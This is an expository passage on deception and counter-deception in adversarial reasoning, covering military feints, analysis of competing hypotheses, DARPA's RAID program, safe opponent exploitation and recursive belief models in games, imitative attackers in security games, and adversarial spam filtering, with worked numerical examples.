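A feint usually requires both showing false activity and hiding real preparations. In the example, an attacker who plans to strike in the south has to show movement in the north and hide preparations in the south, so an analyst who suspects a feint should look for those preparations in the south.

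Stech and Elsässer's list also includes the "double play", in which the deceiver lets the truth slip out in a suspicious way so that the observer dismisses it. An observer who distrusts everything suspicious can therefore also be deceived.

None of these signs proves that an enemy is responsible. Fog can hide a vehicle from a camera just as smoke can, and an informant may invent a report for money rather than on an enemy's orders. Stech and Elsässer call such isolated failures "local" deception and the enemy's coordinated effort "global" deception. A single report may look the same either way. But fog and informants who lie for money are unlikely to support the same false story week after week through different sources, whereas an enemy's coordinated deception should.

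### Listing deception as a hypothesis

Analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) is a procedure for comparing explanations of the same evidence. It was developed by Richards Heuer, a CIA officer. He had researched and taught the deception practices of opposing intelligence services, according to the agency's tribute *Remembering Richards J Heuer*. His *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999) collects articles he wrote for CIA analysts between 1978 and 1986.

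An analyst using ACH draws a table with a column for each hypothesis and a row for each item of evidence, then marks whether each item is consistent with each hypothesis. Items that fit every hypothesis equally well don't help the analyst choose between them. The analyst tentatively favours the hypothesis with the least evidence against it, checks how far that conclusion depends on a few items, and lists future observations that would change it.

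Heuer wanted analysts to take deception seriously from the start. In the chapter *Improving Intelligence Analysis*, he wrote that one hypothesis will often be that another country is trying to mislead the United States. In the chapter *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, he warned against rejecting that hypothesis merely for lack of evidence, since a competent deceiver would leave little to find.

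In the north-south example, northward movement counts against a southern attack if the table has only two columns. If the analyst adds a third column for "south, with a feint", the movement fits that hypothesis about as well as it fits a northern attack. The movement therefore does little to distinguish between a northern attack and a southern one with a feint, but the table doesn't show how likely a feint is.

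Stech and Elsässer argued that analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) could even make analysts easier to deceive, because analysts judge how likely a hypothesis is given the evidence without asking how often that evidence would appear if the hypothesis were false. They imagined inspectors detecting krypton gas in a country and concluding that the country was enriching uranium. But engineers also use krypton to find leaks in pipelines, and a government might release some deliberately to make its neighbours think it had a weapons programme. Krypton is a sign of reprocessing spent nuclear fuel, not of enrichment, but the same reasoning applies.

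Suppose the prior probability that a country has a nuclear programme is 10%. The chance of detectable krypton is 90% if it has a programme and 50% if it doesn't, since pipelines or a bluff could also produce the gas. Detecting krypton then raises the probability of a programme only from 10% to about 17%.

In their modified procedure, ACH-CD, the analyst estimates both probabilities for each item of evidence, as in the feint calculation. The ratio between them shows how much the item matters, which facts a deceiver would most need to hide, and which falsehoods would be most worth displaying. The analyst then knows what to examine more closely.

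Stech and Elsässer illustrated this with the Battle of Midway in June 1942. Japanese planners expected their invasion of the island to surprise the US fleet, but US intelligence had worked out more than 90% of their plan. American carriers were waiting in ambush while false radio traffic suggested that they were still in the Southwest Pacific. Stech and Elsässer gave the ambush a starting probability of 9%. When they added the evidence available to Japan, the probability rose to 70% in May and 98% by 3 June.

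The evidence and probabilities were chosen with the outcome already known, so the example explains the method but doesn't test it. Counting the evidence gave a much closer result: nine items supported an ambush and seven went against it, while eight supported what the Japanese expected and nine went against it. Most of the confidence therefore came from the probabilities assigned to each item.

The Japanese heard plenty of carrier radio traffic from the South Pacific but sighted no American carriers there after 17 May, which was one clue that the traffic might be staged. Stech and Elsässer suggest that Japan could have tested the radio evidence with a feint of its own towards New Guinea or Australia, which might have revealed that the carriers had gone. They took the idea of provoking the enemy into giving more evidence from R. V. Jones, a British scientist who worked in wartime intelligence.

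### Do these methods help analysts?

*The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis* (Dhami, Belton and Mandel, 2019) tested the analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) on 50 analysts at a British intelligence organisation. Half were randomly assigned to learn and use ACH, and the rest used whatever approach they liked. The analysts had to judge which of four fictional tribes a captured man belonged to. They knew each tribe's share of the population and how common each of 12 characteristics was in each tribe. Under Bayes' rule, treating the characteristics as independent, the most likely tribe had a probability of 46%, though it was not the largest tribe.

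| | Trained in ACH | Not trained |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the most likely tribe | 9 of 25 | 8 of 24 |
| Used the tribes' shares of the population | 3 of 25 | 13 of 25 |
| Considered how well each item separated the tribes | 20 of 25 | 8 of 25 |
| Reached a conclusion that matched their own working | 16 of 25 | 16 of 16 |

The trained analysts paid more attention to which evidence was useful, but they were no more accurate. The sample was too small to rule out a modest benefit. ACH gives no guidance on prior probabilities, which may explain why so few of the trained analysts used the population figures. Only five of them followed the rule of counting only the evidence against each hypothesis, so the experiment tested ACH as analysts use it in practice rather than as Heuer designed it.

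Earlier research was also discouraging. Dhami and colleagues describe a study of 24 people in which ACH reduced the tendency to favour an initial hypothesis, but only among those with no experience of analysis. In another study, army intelligence officers resisted using the method even after training and repeated instructions.

The tribes experiment didn't test resistance to deception, because the analysts were told that the captive had taken a truth serum and that all the information was accurate. Dhami and colleagues see no reason why ACH should work better on real problems with unreliable evidence when it didn't help with an easy one. That is a reasonable default, but Heuer hoped ACH would get analysts to consider deception at all, and a task in which every item was true couldn't show that benefit. Karvetski and Mandel (2023), in *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*,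 point out that previous evaluations had also assumed perfectly accurate evidence.

### From CADET to RAID

CADET, the planning program described earlier, doesn't infer the enemy's plan. The commander can tell it what the enemy is likely to do, and it follows one line of actions and reactions without comparing alternatives. Its plans seemed far-sighted to the officers who graded them because it works backwards from key events in the commander's outline, so preparations appear well in advance. Kott and Ownby call this foresight largely an illusion. CADET's practical advantage was that it cut the work on a plan from about 16 person-hours to 0.4.

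DARPA ran a more ambitious programme, Real-time Adversarial Intelligence and Decision-making (RAID), from 2004 to 2008. Its software estimated where a guerrilla-like enemy was during an urban battle, what it would do next and how it might be deceiving its opponent. *Reading the Mind of the Enemy* (Ownby and Kott, 2006) describes two main modules.

The adversarial reasoning module has two parts that predict what the enemy will do. The first estimates the enemy's state of mind, using a network of probabilities that links actions to emotions, desires and goals. It compares the enemy's current behaviour with past behaviour, discards explanations that fit poorly, and uses "ghost" agents to simulate what might happen next. The second part predicts movements by searching for good moves for both sides, with a few general rules to keep the search small enough to finish during a battle. The module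 also recommends moves for its own side, because each side's best move depends on the other's.

The deception reasoning module looks for feints, decoys and hidden units. One of its methods compares what the enemy would give up to attempt a deception with what it would gain if the deception worked. This is one way to estimate a figure like the 60% in the earlier example. The module passes the likely positions of unseen units to the adversarial reasoning module and monitors how that module's predictions change. If the deception reasoning module puts a hidden unit in the wrong place, the predictions that follow will be based on that error.

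### RAID's first games

In 2005, DARPA compared RAID with people in a simulated city. Blue, the friendly side, had 18 four-soldier teams and five armoured vehicles. Red, the enemy, had 20 teams of three. Five experienced players controlled Red and could use any tactics.

Each Blue commander played the same starting situation twice, several days apart, once with RAID and once with a staff of two operations experts and two intelligence experts. The order varied between pairs. The organisers didn't tell the Red players which opponent they faced, and the players said in interviews afterwards that they couldn't work it out.

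The commander scored higher with RAID in 11 of 18 pairs. This is weak evidence, since 18 tosses of a fair coin give at least 11 heads about 24% of the time. In the second of the two experiments, which had nine pairs, the commander averaged 75.5 with RAID and 72.3 with the staff. Ownby and Kott put the statistical significance of that difference at 81%, well below the usual 95%. The commander also had to follow RAID's general recommendations, so the scores reflect RAID's battle plans as well as its predictions about the enemy.

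The staff's average error in predicting where enemy teams would go was twice as large as RAID's. But both sides could see the position, strength and movement of every unit, so the games didn't test whether RAID could find concealed forces.

Red could still feint, and deliberately did so nine times. RAID identified four of the feints and the staff identified three, a difference that Ownby and Kott acknowledge isn't statistically significant. These counts also omit false alarms, which matter because a program that raised an alarm at every movement would have caught all nine feints.

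In one game, RAID identified a Red team on Blue's flank as "cowardly". The Blue commander carried on without reinforcing the flank, and the team never attacked. The organisers had told certain Red teams to act out particular emotions and log what they did, so that such judgements could be checked. But a real enemy could make a team look timid for an hour and then attack with it.

### Games with most of the enemy hidden

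Later games were more realistic. Kott and Milks (2016), in *Approaches to Validation of Information Fusion Systems*, report that each side typically began with information on only 20–25% of the opposing force. Blue then received only the observations its soldiers and sensors could realistically make, which were partial and possibly wrong. Red used ambushes, concealment and civilian spies. Each experiment had 20 to 30 games, half with human staff and half with RAID.

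The researchers measured accuracy by drawing a circle around each estimated enemy position and enlarging all the circles together until they contained half of the enemy's true positions. A smaller radius means a better estimate.

| Measure | RAID | Human staff |
|---|---|---|
| Radius within which 60% of estimates fell | 76 metres | 115 metres |
| Share of estimates with a radius of 50 metres or less | 33.9% | 9.6% |

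This is much stronger evidence for RAID than the 11 wins in 18 pairs, but the two sets of estimates were recorded differently. The computer logged RAID's estimates every minute. The staff worked out each estimate and entered it by hand, and Kott and Milks give the interval as a few minutes in one place and about 15 minutes in another. A person walks 39 metres, the gap between the two radii in the first row, in about half a minute. If the researchers compared a staff estimate with enemy positions even a few minutes later, some of the error may have come from the delay.

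Kott and Milks also note that the measure uses only the better half of each estimate, and that requiring it to cover 60% of the enemy's positions could have changed the conclusions significantly. With 20 enemy teams, an estimate could score well while missing ten of them, which might well be the ten that had hidden best. The results also don't separate the effect of deception reasoning from simpler advantages, such as never forgetting a unit.

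Kott, Buchler and Schaefer (2015) suggest in *Kinetic and Cyber* that the staff did worse mainly because of cognitive biases. The staff often applied a pattern or doctrine they had already learned and discounted evidence against it, which led to gross errors when Red changed tactics. Staff who conferred more also made less accurate estimates. Kott and colleagues suggest that conferring used up attention, though a confusing battle could have caused both the discussion and the errors.

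### Why compare a program with people?

The obvious way to validate such a program is to compare its estimates with the truth. Kott and Milks argue that this mixes up the quality of the program with the skill of the enemy. If S is the true state of the battlefield, then

estimate = F(R(D(S)))

where D is what the deceiver does to the available information, R is what Blue's observers report, and F is the program. A large error could come from a poor program, poor observers or a brilliant deceiver.

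They propose testing the program against an accepted standard, such as human experts who receive the same information. Suppose the program is wrong by 40 metres and the experts by 60 when the deceiver is clumsy, and the program is wrong by 140 metres and the experts by 160 when the deceiver is skilled. If the test allowed errors of up to 100 metres, the program would pass in the first case and fail in the second. Compared with the experts, it is 20 metres more accurate in both cases.

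RAID and the staff worked in different games, so the researchers couldn't compare them on identical information and had to assume the two groups of games were similar overall. Real battles would have been a more convincing test, but Kott and Milks found very few with reliable enough records of where the enemy had been.

Their argument assumes that a better deceiver fools the program and the experts to about the same extent. This may fail if the enemy knows the program. The cyclic attack beat KataGo, a superhuman Go program, but lost to human amateurs, because its creators had trained it against KataGo. RAID's opponents had no such opportunity, since they didn't know whether they were facing RAID or people. This made the comparison fair, but it didn't test RAID against an enemy who had studied it and designed a deception for it. Even a program that outperforms experts can be wrong too often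 to rely on.

### Which sources an enemy can distort

Kott and Milks divide the information available to a commander by how easily the enemy can interfere with it:

| Hard for the enemy to distort | Easier to distort |
|---|---|
| Blue's own forces, plans and current positions | Reports of enemy positions, strength and gunfire |
| Detailed maps of the ground and buildings | Estimates of the enemy's morale, intentions and plans |
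| Places where civilians gather, and religious sites | Earlier information about the enemy's tactics and preferences |
| Records of past incidents, such as roadside bombs | Predictions of how different battle plans would turn out |

The division is only relative, because an enemy who can interfere with satellite navigation may be able to falsify Blue's own positions, and one who plants roadside bombs can place them to suggest a false pattern.

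In terms of the earlier calculation, evidence is hard to falsify if a feint makes it hardly any more likely. Suppose the observer is 58% sure of a northern attack and then learns that the enemy has moved its only heavy bridging equipment north. A northern attacker would do this with probability 0.7. A southern attacker would need the equipment in the south, so the probability is 0.1 whether or not that attacker is feinting. The chance of a northern attack rises to

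(0.8 × 0.7) ÷ (0.8 × 0.7 + 0.58 × 0.1) = 0.91

A second troop movement, by contrast, left the observer's confidence at 57%. But the bridging equipment is useful evidence only if it is real. If a feinting enemy displays convincing dummies 70% of the time, confidence rises only to 59%. The observer then needs a way to tell real equipment from dummies, such as a second kind of sensor.

A program can apply the same principle by estimating, for each source, how likely its evidence would be if the enemy were feinting. It can use maps and its own side's positions to rule out some enemy plans, because a team can't cross a river where there is no bridge. It can then use reports of enemy movement to choose among the remaining plans, giving less weight to reports the enemy could easily stage.

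## Opponents who behave so as to be misread

A feint misleads an observer about one plan, but an opponent who meets the same learner repeatedly can also mislead it about how he usually behaves.

Suppose one player hides a coin in one hand and a learner guesses which hand. The learner wins a point from the hider for a correct guess and loses a point to the hider for a wrong one. They play ten rounds, and the last is worth 50 points. The hider uses his left hand in the first nine rounds, and the learner guesses left every time and wins nine points. In the tenth round the hider switches hands, the learner guesses left again, and the hider finishes 50 − 9 = 41 points ahead.

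The learner used a standard estimate, which puts the chance of another left at 10/11, or 91%, after nine lefts in nine rounds. But that estimate treats the nine rounds as a sample of the hider's habits, when he chose all nine knowing what the tenth was worth. The learner couldn't tell from those rounds whether he was following a habit or a plan.

The plan can work even if the learner has doubts. If the learner guesses left in the last round with probability g, the hider's average profit over the whole match is

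50 × (2g − 1) − 9

This is positive whenever g is above 0.59.

*Safe and Robust Subgame Exploitation in Imperfect Information Games* (2024) credits the computer scientist Tuomas Sandholm with describing, in 2007, the problem of being taught and then exploited. It affects any agent that builds a model of its opponent from experience and plays the best response to that model. In *A Survey on Opponent Modeling in Adversarial Domains*, Nashed and Zilberstein (2022) point out that researchers who model opponents almost always assume that more accurate estimates of the opponent will lead to better play. Researchers seldom state this assumption, and many test only how well a model predicts. Nashed and Zilberstein also warn that a method of exploiting opponents may itself be exploitable.

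It also notes that a learner may do better by waiting to use what it knows, since the opponent could notice and change its behavior. The learner in the coin game could in principle mislead its opponent in return by deliberately losing a few low-stakes rounds.

People are vulnerable too. In *Recursive Adversarial Reasoning in the Rock, Paper, Scissors Game*, Brockbank and Vul had pairs of people play 300 rounds against each other. Players noticed and exploited patterns in their opponents' moves, though far less than they could have.

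### Risking only what the opponent has given away

If the learner guesses at random, no hider can beat it on average. That guaranteed average, zero here, is the value of the game. Every finite two-player zero-sum game, in which one side wins exactly what the other loses, has such a value and a strategy that guarantees it. *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies* (Jeary and Turrini, 2023) describes safe exploitation as trying to profit from an opponent's mistakes while still guaranteeing at least this value on average.

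The method comes from *Safe Opponent Exploitation* (Ganzfried and Sandholm, 2015). In outline, the learner keeps a budget that starts at zero. After each round, it calculates what its strategy would earn on average against the opponent's actual move, subtracts the value of the game and adds the result to the budget. It may then use any strategy whose average payoff, in the worst case, falls below the value of the game by no more than the budget.

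Suppose the learner has a budget of nine when the 50-point round begins. It can guess left 59% of the time. If the hider switches hands, the learner loses an average of 50 × (0.59 − 0.41) = 9, which brings it back to zero. If he keeps to his left hand, the learner gains another nine on average. The hider's plan also only breaks even when the learner guesses left 59% of the time.

Under the strict rule, though, the learner could never have built that budget. With a budget of zero, it has to guess at random, and a random guess gains nothing on average wherever the coin is. The budget grows only if the opponent makes a mistake that leaves him worse off even against the learner's safest strategy. Ganzfried and Sandholm call such a mistake a gift. The coin game and rock-paper-scissors have no gifts. Poker has them, because some plays, such as folding an unbeatable hand, lose money against any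 sound opponent. If the hider could also skip an ordinary round by giving up a point, each skipped round would be a gift, and nine of them would give the learner nine points to risk.

Points won by luck don't count as gifts. Suppose the learner guesses at random in one round and, if it wins, risks the point on a predictable guess in the next. A hider who expects this takes the point back. Half the time the learner wins a point and then loses it, and half the time it loses a point and then breaks even on average in the next round. Its average total is −0.5, below the average of zero it could guarantee by guessing at random in both rounds.

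Safe exploitation in this form needs two players with exactly opposed interests, known payoffs, a known strategy that guarantees the value, and enough information about the opponent's moves to work out the budget. A commander or a network defender rarely has all of these. Jeary and Turrini point out that even in large card games such as no-limit Texas hold 'em, players have only approximate equilibrium strategies, which a perfect opponent could beat. Their method replaces the value of the game with the worst average result the player's own strategy could produce. If an approximate strategy could lose up to 0.3 points a hand, the guarantee becomes −0.3 instead of zero.

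*Safe and Robust Subgame Exploitation in Imperfect Information Games* proposes a similar relaxation, adaptation safety, which lets a player adapt to an opponent as long as the adapted strategy is no easier to exploit than the one the player would otherwise have used. In poker tests, a search method based on this rule exploited opponents better than earlier methods did and was harder to exploit.

Another option, used in *Safe Observation Capacity for Opponent Exploitation under Showdown Censoring* (2026), is to allow a fixed amount of risk from the start. The learner begins with a strategy whose worst case is known, and every later strategy, including those it tries only to learn something, must have a worst case no more than ρ worse than that. In the one-point rounds of the coin game, a ρ of 0.1 would let the learner guess left up to 55% of the time. This avoids the difficulty of starting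 from zero. But the allowance applies to each strategy separately, so an opponent who always anticipated the learner could win 100 points on average over 1,000 rounds.

A designer can also choose how far to trust the model. *Continual Depth-limited Responses for Computing Counter-strategies in Sequential Games* (2021) describes a way to balance exploiting an opponent who behaves as the model predicts against staying safe from one who doesn't. *Safe Equilibrium* (2022) reports that, for some settings of an earlier method of this kind, a player could become much harder to exploit while winning only a little less against the modelled opponent.

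### Attackers who imitate another kind of attacker

In a security game, a defender commits to a patrol plan, and an attacker who has watched the patrols picks a target. Game theorists call this a leader-follower or Stackelberg game, and some researchers also use it to train classifiers against a modelled attacker. The defender's best plan depends on how much the attacker wants each target. If she doesn't know this, she can try different plans and learn from the attacks, but this lets the attacker influence what she learns.

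Suppose one patrol guards two buildings, A and B. The defender loses 6 if an attack on A succeeds and 4 if an attack on B succeeds, and an attack on the guarded building achieves nothing. The attacker values A at 1 and B at 4. If the patrol spends a share c of its time at A, he gains an average of 1 × (1 − c) by attacking A and 4 × c by attacking B, so he prefers B once c passes 20%. A defender who knows this keeps the patrol at A just over 20% of the time. The attacker then chooses B, where he fails about 80% of the time, and she loses an average of about 0.8 per attack.

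Now suppose she has to learn his preferences. The attacker can behave as if his values were almost the same as hers, 6 for A and 4 for B. While she experiments, he attacks A until the patrol spends almost 60% of its time there, then switches to B. She concludes that she needs almost 60% coverage at A to push him towards B, the building she values less.

| | Patrol's time at A | Building attacked | Defender's average loss |
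|---|---|---|---|
| Defender knows the attacker's real preferences | 20% | B | 0.8 |
| Attacker imitates someone who values the buildings as she does | 60% | B | 2.4 |
| Defender learns nothing and guards against the worst case | 60% | Either | 2.4 |

The pretence lowers his payoff at first. For example, if the patrol is at A 40% of the time, attacking A earns him 0.6, when attacking B would have earned 1.6. Once the defender settles on her plan, he earns about 1.6 more per attack than he would have by behaving honestly. The defender ends up no better off than if she had ignored the attacks and used the worst-case plan, which doesn't require knowing anything about the attacker.

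Gan, Guo and colleagues (2019) found in *Manipulating a Learning Defender and Ways to Counteract* that an attacker who responds untruthfully normally leads the defender to learn the strategy that guards against the worst case, so the learning achieves nothing. Their remedy is for the defender to commit to a policy that specifies which plan she will use for each kind of attacker she appears to face. They gave an efficient algorithm for finding the best such policy, and a rougher method for when the attacker's possible preferences are infinite in number or unknown. In their experiments, both did significantly better than ignoring the manipulation.

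The two-building example shows how a policy of this kind can help. Suppose the defender knows that the attacker values building A at either 1 or 6 and the other building at 4. If he appears to value A at 6, she guards it 59% of the time instead of 60%. An attacker who really values A at 6 now prefers to attack it, and her loss rises from 2.4 to 2.46. But an attacker who values A at 1 must also attack it to keep up the act. That earns him only 0.41, about half of what he would get by being honest, so he no longer has a reason to pretend.

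That depends on the impostor continuing to act on the preferences he is imitating. If he can stop imitating them once the patrols are fixed, he attacks B and earns 2.36. It also depends on the list of possible attackers being short, because an attacker who could imitate any preferences would imitate slightly different ones.

Nguyen, Wang and colleagues (2019) studied an attacker who plans over a known number of encounters and can weigh early losses against later gains in *Deception in Finitely Repeated Security Games*. They worked out the best strategies for both sides and found that a defender who allows for deception can greatly reduce her losses. In *Imitative Attacker Deception in Stackelberg Security Games*, Nguyen and Xu (2019) found that an attacker's imitation could cause a learning defender large losses. Both papers analyse computed games with payoffs the researchers set, so they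 show that an incentive to deceive exists, but not how often real attackers act on it.

### Beliefs about beliefs

A defender who adopts such a policy is reasoning about what the attacker expects her to infer. An interactive partially observable Markov decision process, or I-POMDP, is one formal way to represent this. In an ordinary POMDP, an agent can't see the full state of the world, so it assigns a probability to each possible state, updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule and chooses actions by their expected long-run reward. In an I-POMDP, the agent also assigns probabilities to another agent's goals and beliefs, which may include beliefs about the first agent.

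The number of layers is the agent's depth of mentalising. Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2026), in *ℵ-IPOMDP*, start the count at −1:

- An agent at depth −1 reacts to what happens and has no model of anyone else.
- An agent at depth 0 assumes that the other is at depth −1 and tries to work out what it wants.
- An agent at depth 1 assumes that the other is at depth 0. It can therefore predict how its own actions will change the other's beliefs, and what the other will do as a result.

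An agent at depth 1 can manipulate one at depth 0 because it can simulate the victim's reasoning in advance, test different actions and pick the one that leads to the most useful mistake. The victim can't do the same. In the north-south example, an observer could allow for deception by adding a feint to the list of possible plans. An agent at depth 0 can't add one, because its list contains only opponents who don't think about it. Bayes' rule divides all the probability among the entries on the list, so evidence produced by a deceiver makes the victim more confident in one of the wrong entries.

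Adding another layer to the victim helps against this deceiver, but not against one with a further layer. However many layers an agent has, it can't fully represent an opponent who contains a complete model of it, because that would require it to contain a model of itself from the outside. Layers also require a lot of computation. Nashed and Zilberstein note that the computation for an I-POMDP is likely to grow double-exponentially even under simplifying assumptions, so most work relies on approximations.

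### A sender who pretends to be random

Alon and colleagues demonstrated the problem with simulated agents in a repeated ultimatum game. In each of 12 rounds, a sender receives one unit of money and offers the receiver a share of it, in multiples of a tenth. They split the money as offered if the receiver accepts, and neither gets anything if the receiver refuses.

The receiver is at depth 0 and believes the sender is one of three kinds. One makes offers at random. The other two want to keep at least 10% or at least 50% of the money, start with offers close to zero, and raise them when the receiver refuses. The receiver refuses low offers from a sender who bargains until they stop improving, but accepts any offer from a random sender, because refusing has no effect on later offers. This works well against simple senders, because their first offer usually reveals which kind they are.

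A sender at depth 1 knows all this. It opens with a fairly high offer, which a bargaining sender would be very unlikely to make, so the receiver concludes that the sender is random. The sender then lowers its offers sharply. Because a random sender is equally likely to make any offer, a run of low offers is as likely as any other particular run, so the receiver keeps its wrong belief throughout the game and goes on accepting. The sender kept about 40% to 70% more than the receiver expected it to, depending on the sender's own minimum.

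The generous first offer works like the nine lost points in the coin game. The deceiver accepts a small loss so that the victim learns a false rule.

### Noticing deception without understanding it

The receiver can't represent the sender's strategy, but it could notice that a supposedly random sender has become remarkably stingy. Alon and colleagues' ℵ-IPOMDP (the symbol is the Hebrew letter aleph) adds this ability to an I-POMDP. After each round, the agent goes through the following steps:

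1. For each kind of opponent on its list, it simulates 200 possible games up to the present round.
2. It checks whether the opponent's actual moves are typical of that kind. If the moves should be independent of one another, it can compare how often each occurs with how often it should. Otherwise it compresses the record of moves with gzip, an ordinary file-compression program, and compares the result with the compressed simulations. A sender who keeps repeating one low offer produces a record that compresses too well.
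3. It checks whether its own total reward is within the range that the simulations predict for that kind of opponent.
4. It rules out any kind that fails either check, and never reconsiders it.
5. Once it has ruled out every kind, it stops relying on its beliefs about the opponent and switches to a defensive policy.

The defensive policy depends on the game. In a zero-sum game, the agent plays minimax, the strategy with the best worst case. In the ultimatum game, the agent, as receiver, refuses every further offer. This also hurts the receiver, but a sender at depth 1 can foresee the refusals and has a reason not to provoke them.

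Two settings control how strict the checks are. With its setting at 0.1, the reward check accepts totals between the 10th and 90th percentiles of the simulations. At 0.3, it accepts only those between the 30th and 70th. The compression check works the same way.

With the compression setting at 0.1 and the reward setting at 0.3, the mechanism cut the ratio of the sender's total earnings to the receiver's by more than 40%. The deceivers still posed as random senders, but they had to vary their offers and make some higher ones to pass the checks, so they gained less from posing. In most cases the reward check detected them first.

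### What suspicion costs

The mechanism could narrow the gap between the two players without raising the receiver's reward. Without it, the deceived receiver averaged about 0.1 per round. Against the sender seeking only 10%, most combinations of the two settings raised that average and the best doubled it, but some cut it by more than half. Against the sender seeking 50%, the receiver did better than 0.1 only when both settings were at their loosest. At stricter settings, that sender could not profitably pass as random, so the game soon broke down and both players earned little.

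The receiver also punished genuinely random senders. Accepting everything from one should earn the receiver 0.5 per round, but even loose settings reduced this to about 0.4. A random sender doesn't respond to refusals, so punishing it only loses the receiver money.

These false alarms follow from the design. At any one check, about a fifth of honest opponents fall outside the 10th to 90th percentiles, and about three-fifths fall outside the 30th to 70th. The agent repeats the checks every round and a single failure is final, so the chance of a false alarm grows with each round. In the simulations, the chance of wrongly rejecting a random sender stayed below one half at the loosest settings and came close to certainty at the strictest.

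No tested setting was best against all three senders. The receiver gained at most about 0.1 per round against the sender content with 10%, and lost about 0.1 with random senders at loose settings. On these rough figures, even if one setting produced both results, the receiver would benefit overall only if it met more of these deceivers than random senders. An agent that seldom meets deceivers would earn more by trusting everyone. Alon and colleagues accept that the mechanism is too aggressive, and suggest replacing its yes-or-no verdicts with a degree of confidence.

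The receiver also had an unusually accurate list of the simple senders it might face. In practice, an opponent may look strange because the agent's model is wrong, and these checks can't distinguish a modelling error from a trick. Alon and colleagues compare an oversensitive version of the mechanism to paranoia.

### When a bluffer meets a deeper player

The zero-sum test was kinder to the mechanism. Chance picks one of two payoff tables, and the simulated agents then play 12 rounds with it. One player chooses a row and knows which table is in use. The other chooses a column and doesn't know. Neither sees any payoffs until the end, so the column player can learn about the table only from the row player's moves. The numbers are what the row player wins from the column player:

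| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table 1, top row | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Table 1, bottom row | 4 | 0 | −2 |
| Table 2, top row | 0 | 4 | −2 |
| Table 2, bottom row | 0 | 4 | 2 |

Suppose the first table is in use. A simple row player picks the top row, which has the higher average. A column player at depth 0 infers the table from this choice and picks the middle column, so neither player wins anything. A row player at depth 1 opens with the bottom row instead, as a simple player would with the second table. The column player wrongly infers that the second table is in use, picks the left column and loses 4.

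But the bluff fails against a column player at depth 2, who recognises it and answers the bottom row with the right-hand column, winning 2. The bluffer can't model an opponent who recognises the bluff, so it treats the unexpected choice as chance and keeps losing.

When Alon and colleagues gave the bluffer the ℵ mechanism, it noticed that the column player was not behaving like an agent at depth 0. Only the mechanism's check on moves could reveal this, because the rewards were hidden. The bluffer then switched to minimax, which here means choosing the top row, as an honest player would. The column player went back to the middle column and the payoffs returned to zero. An agent loses much less by being suspicious here than in the ultimatum game, since minimax doesn't require it to harm itself to harm the opponent. However, the mechanism protected a deceiver from a more sophisticated deceiver,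 not the original victim, the column player at depth 0.

Alon and colleagues assume that the deceiver knows how the checks work and so can stay within them. They argue that the checks still limit the harm, because the deceiver must at some point depart from the behaviour it is imitating in order to profit. If it never departed, the victim would already be playing the best response to it.

This mechanism works when the profit builds up over many rounds. In the coin game, the hider departs from his pattern only once. His nine lefts and the learner's winnings are both what the learner would expect from someone who always uses his left hand, so neither check detects anything until the learner has lost the 50 points. Alon and colleagues acknowledge that the mechanism should also guard against last-minute betrayal. A limit on how much the learner may stake does so, because it applies before the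 hider has done anything unusual.

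## Training a model against a predicted attacker

Researchers have also built predictions of an opponent's behaviour into ordinary classifiers. Spam filtering is the usual test case. Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) pointed out in *Adversarial Classification* that a filter designed to follow drift doesn't allow for spam that changes in response to the filter.

### What the spammer would have sent

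Dalvi and colleagues treated spam filtering as a game. The spammer gains when spam gets through, but each change to a message reduces that gain, since a heavily altered message may no longer sell the product. The filter is a naive Bayes classifier, which scores each word by how strongly it suggests spam and adds up the scores.

The spammer looks for the cheapest changes that bring the total below the filter's threshold. Suppose a message is 3 points over. Deleting "prize" would remove 3.5 points but cost 4 in lost sales. Adding "meeting" and "agenda" would remove 2 points each and cost 1 each. The spammer adds both words if getting through is worth more than their combined cost of 2.

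A defender who can predict this can work out which original messages the spammer would have turned into the one that arrived. Suppose half of all mail is spam and the filter looks only for "prize" and "meeting":

| Words in the message | Share of legitimate mail | Share of spam, unaltered | Share of spam once spammers add "meeting" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Prize" only | 2% | 60% | 0% |
| Both words | 4% | 2% | 62% |
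| Anything else | 94% | 38% | 38% |

An ordinary filter gives a message with both words a 2/(2 + 4) chance of being spam, or 33%, and lets it through. A filter that accounts for spammers adding the second word puts the chance at 62/(62 + 4), or 94%, and blocks the message. It lets through messages containing only "prize", because its calculation assumes that every spammer would have added the second word.

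The usual solution to such a game is a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies where neither side can do better by changing only its own. Finding one is normally impractical here, since even ten words allow 1,024 possible messages and 2¹⁰²⁴ ways to divide them into spam and legitimate mail. Dalvi and colleagues therefore had the two sides move in turn. The defender trains a filter on unaltered mail, the spammer finds the best response to it, and the defender then finds the best response to the spammer. They mainly studied one move by each side, and reported that the adjusted filter could greatly outperform an ordinary one.

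The method assumes that each side knows all of the other's costs and gains, and that the spammer knows the original filter exactly. Dalvi and colleagues admitted that this was unlikely in practice, and Lowd and Meek called this assumption unrealistic in *Adversarial Learning*.

### When the defender moves first

An email provider has a filter in place before the spammer writes the next message. Brückner and Scheffer, in *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems*, modelled this as a leader-follower game, like the patrol game described earlier. In outline, the defender solves

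choose θ to minimise: defender's cost(θ, a*(θ))

where a*(θ) is the a that minimises: attacker's cost(θ, a)

As before, θ stands for the model's parameters, and a stands for the way the attacker changes the data. Adversarial training is the special case in which the attacker gains whatever the defender loses. A spammer's interests differ because he has to pay for changes and gains nothing when the filter blocks a legitimate email. The defender may therefore be able to make evasion unprofitable.

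Suppose spam normally scores 10, lowering the score costs the spammer 1 per point, and getting through is worth 6 to him. If the filter blocks everything above 8, he can get through at a cost of 2. If it blocks everything above 3.9, evasion would cost him 6.1, so he doesn't try. The lower threshold stops the spam, but it also blocks any legitimate mail that scores above 3.9.

The solution depends on knowing the spammer's costs and gains. If getting through is actually worth 8 to him, he pays the 6.1, and the defender blocks legitimate mail without stopping any of this spam. Rios Insua, Naveiro and colleagues write in *Adversarial Machine Learning: Perspectives from Adversarial Risk Analysis* that Brückner and Scheffer's model requires the defender to know the attacker's costs and possible actions perfectly, and the attacker to know the defender's model. Even with this knowledge, one optimisation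 nested inside another is hard to solve, so Brückner and Scheffer used simple kinds of model whose solutions they could derive.

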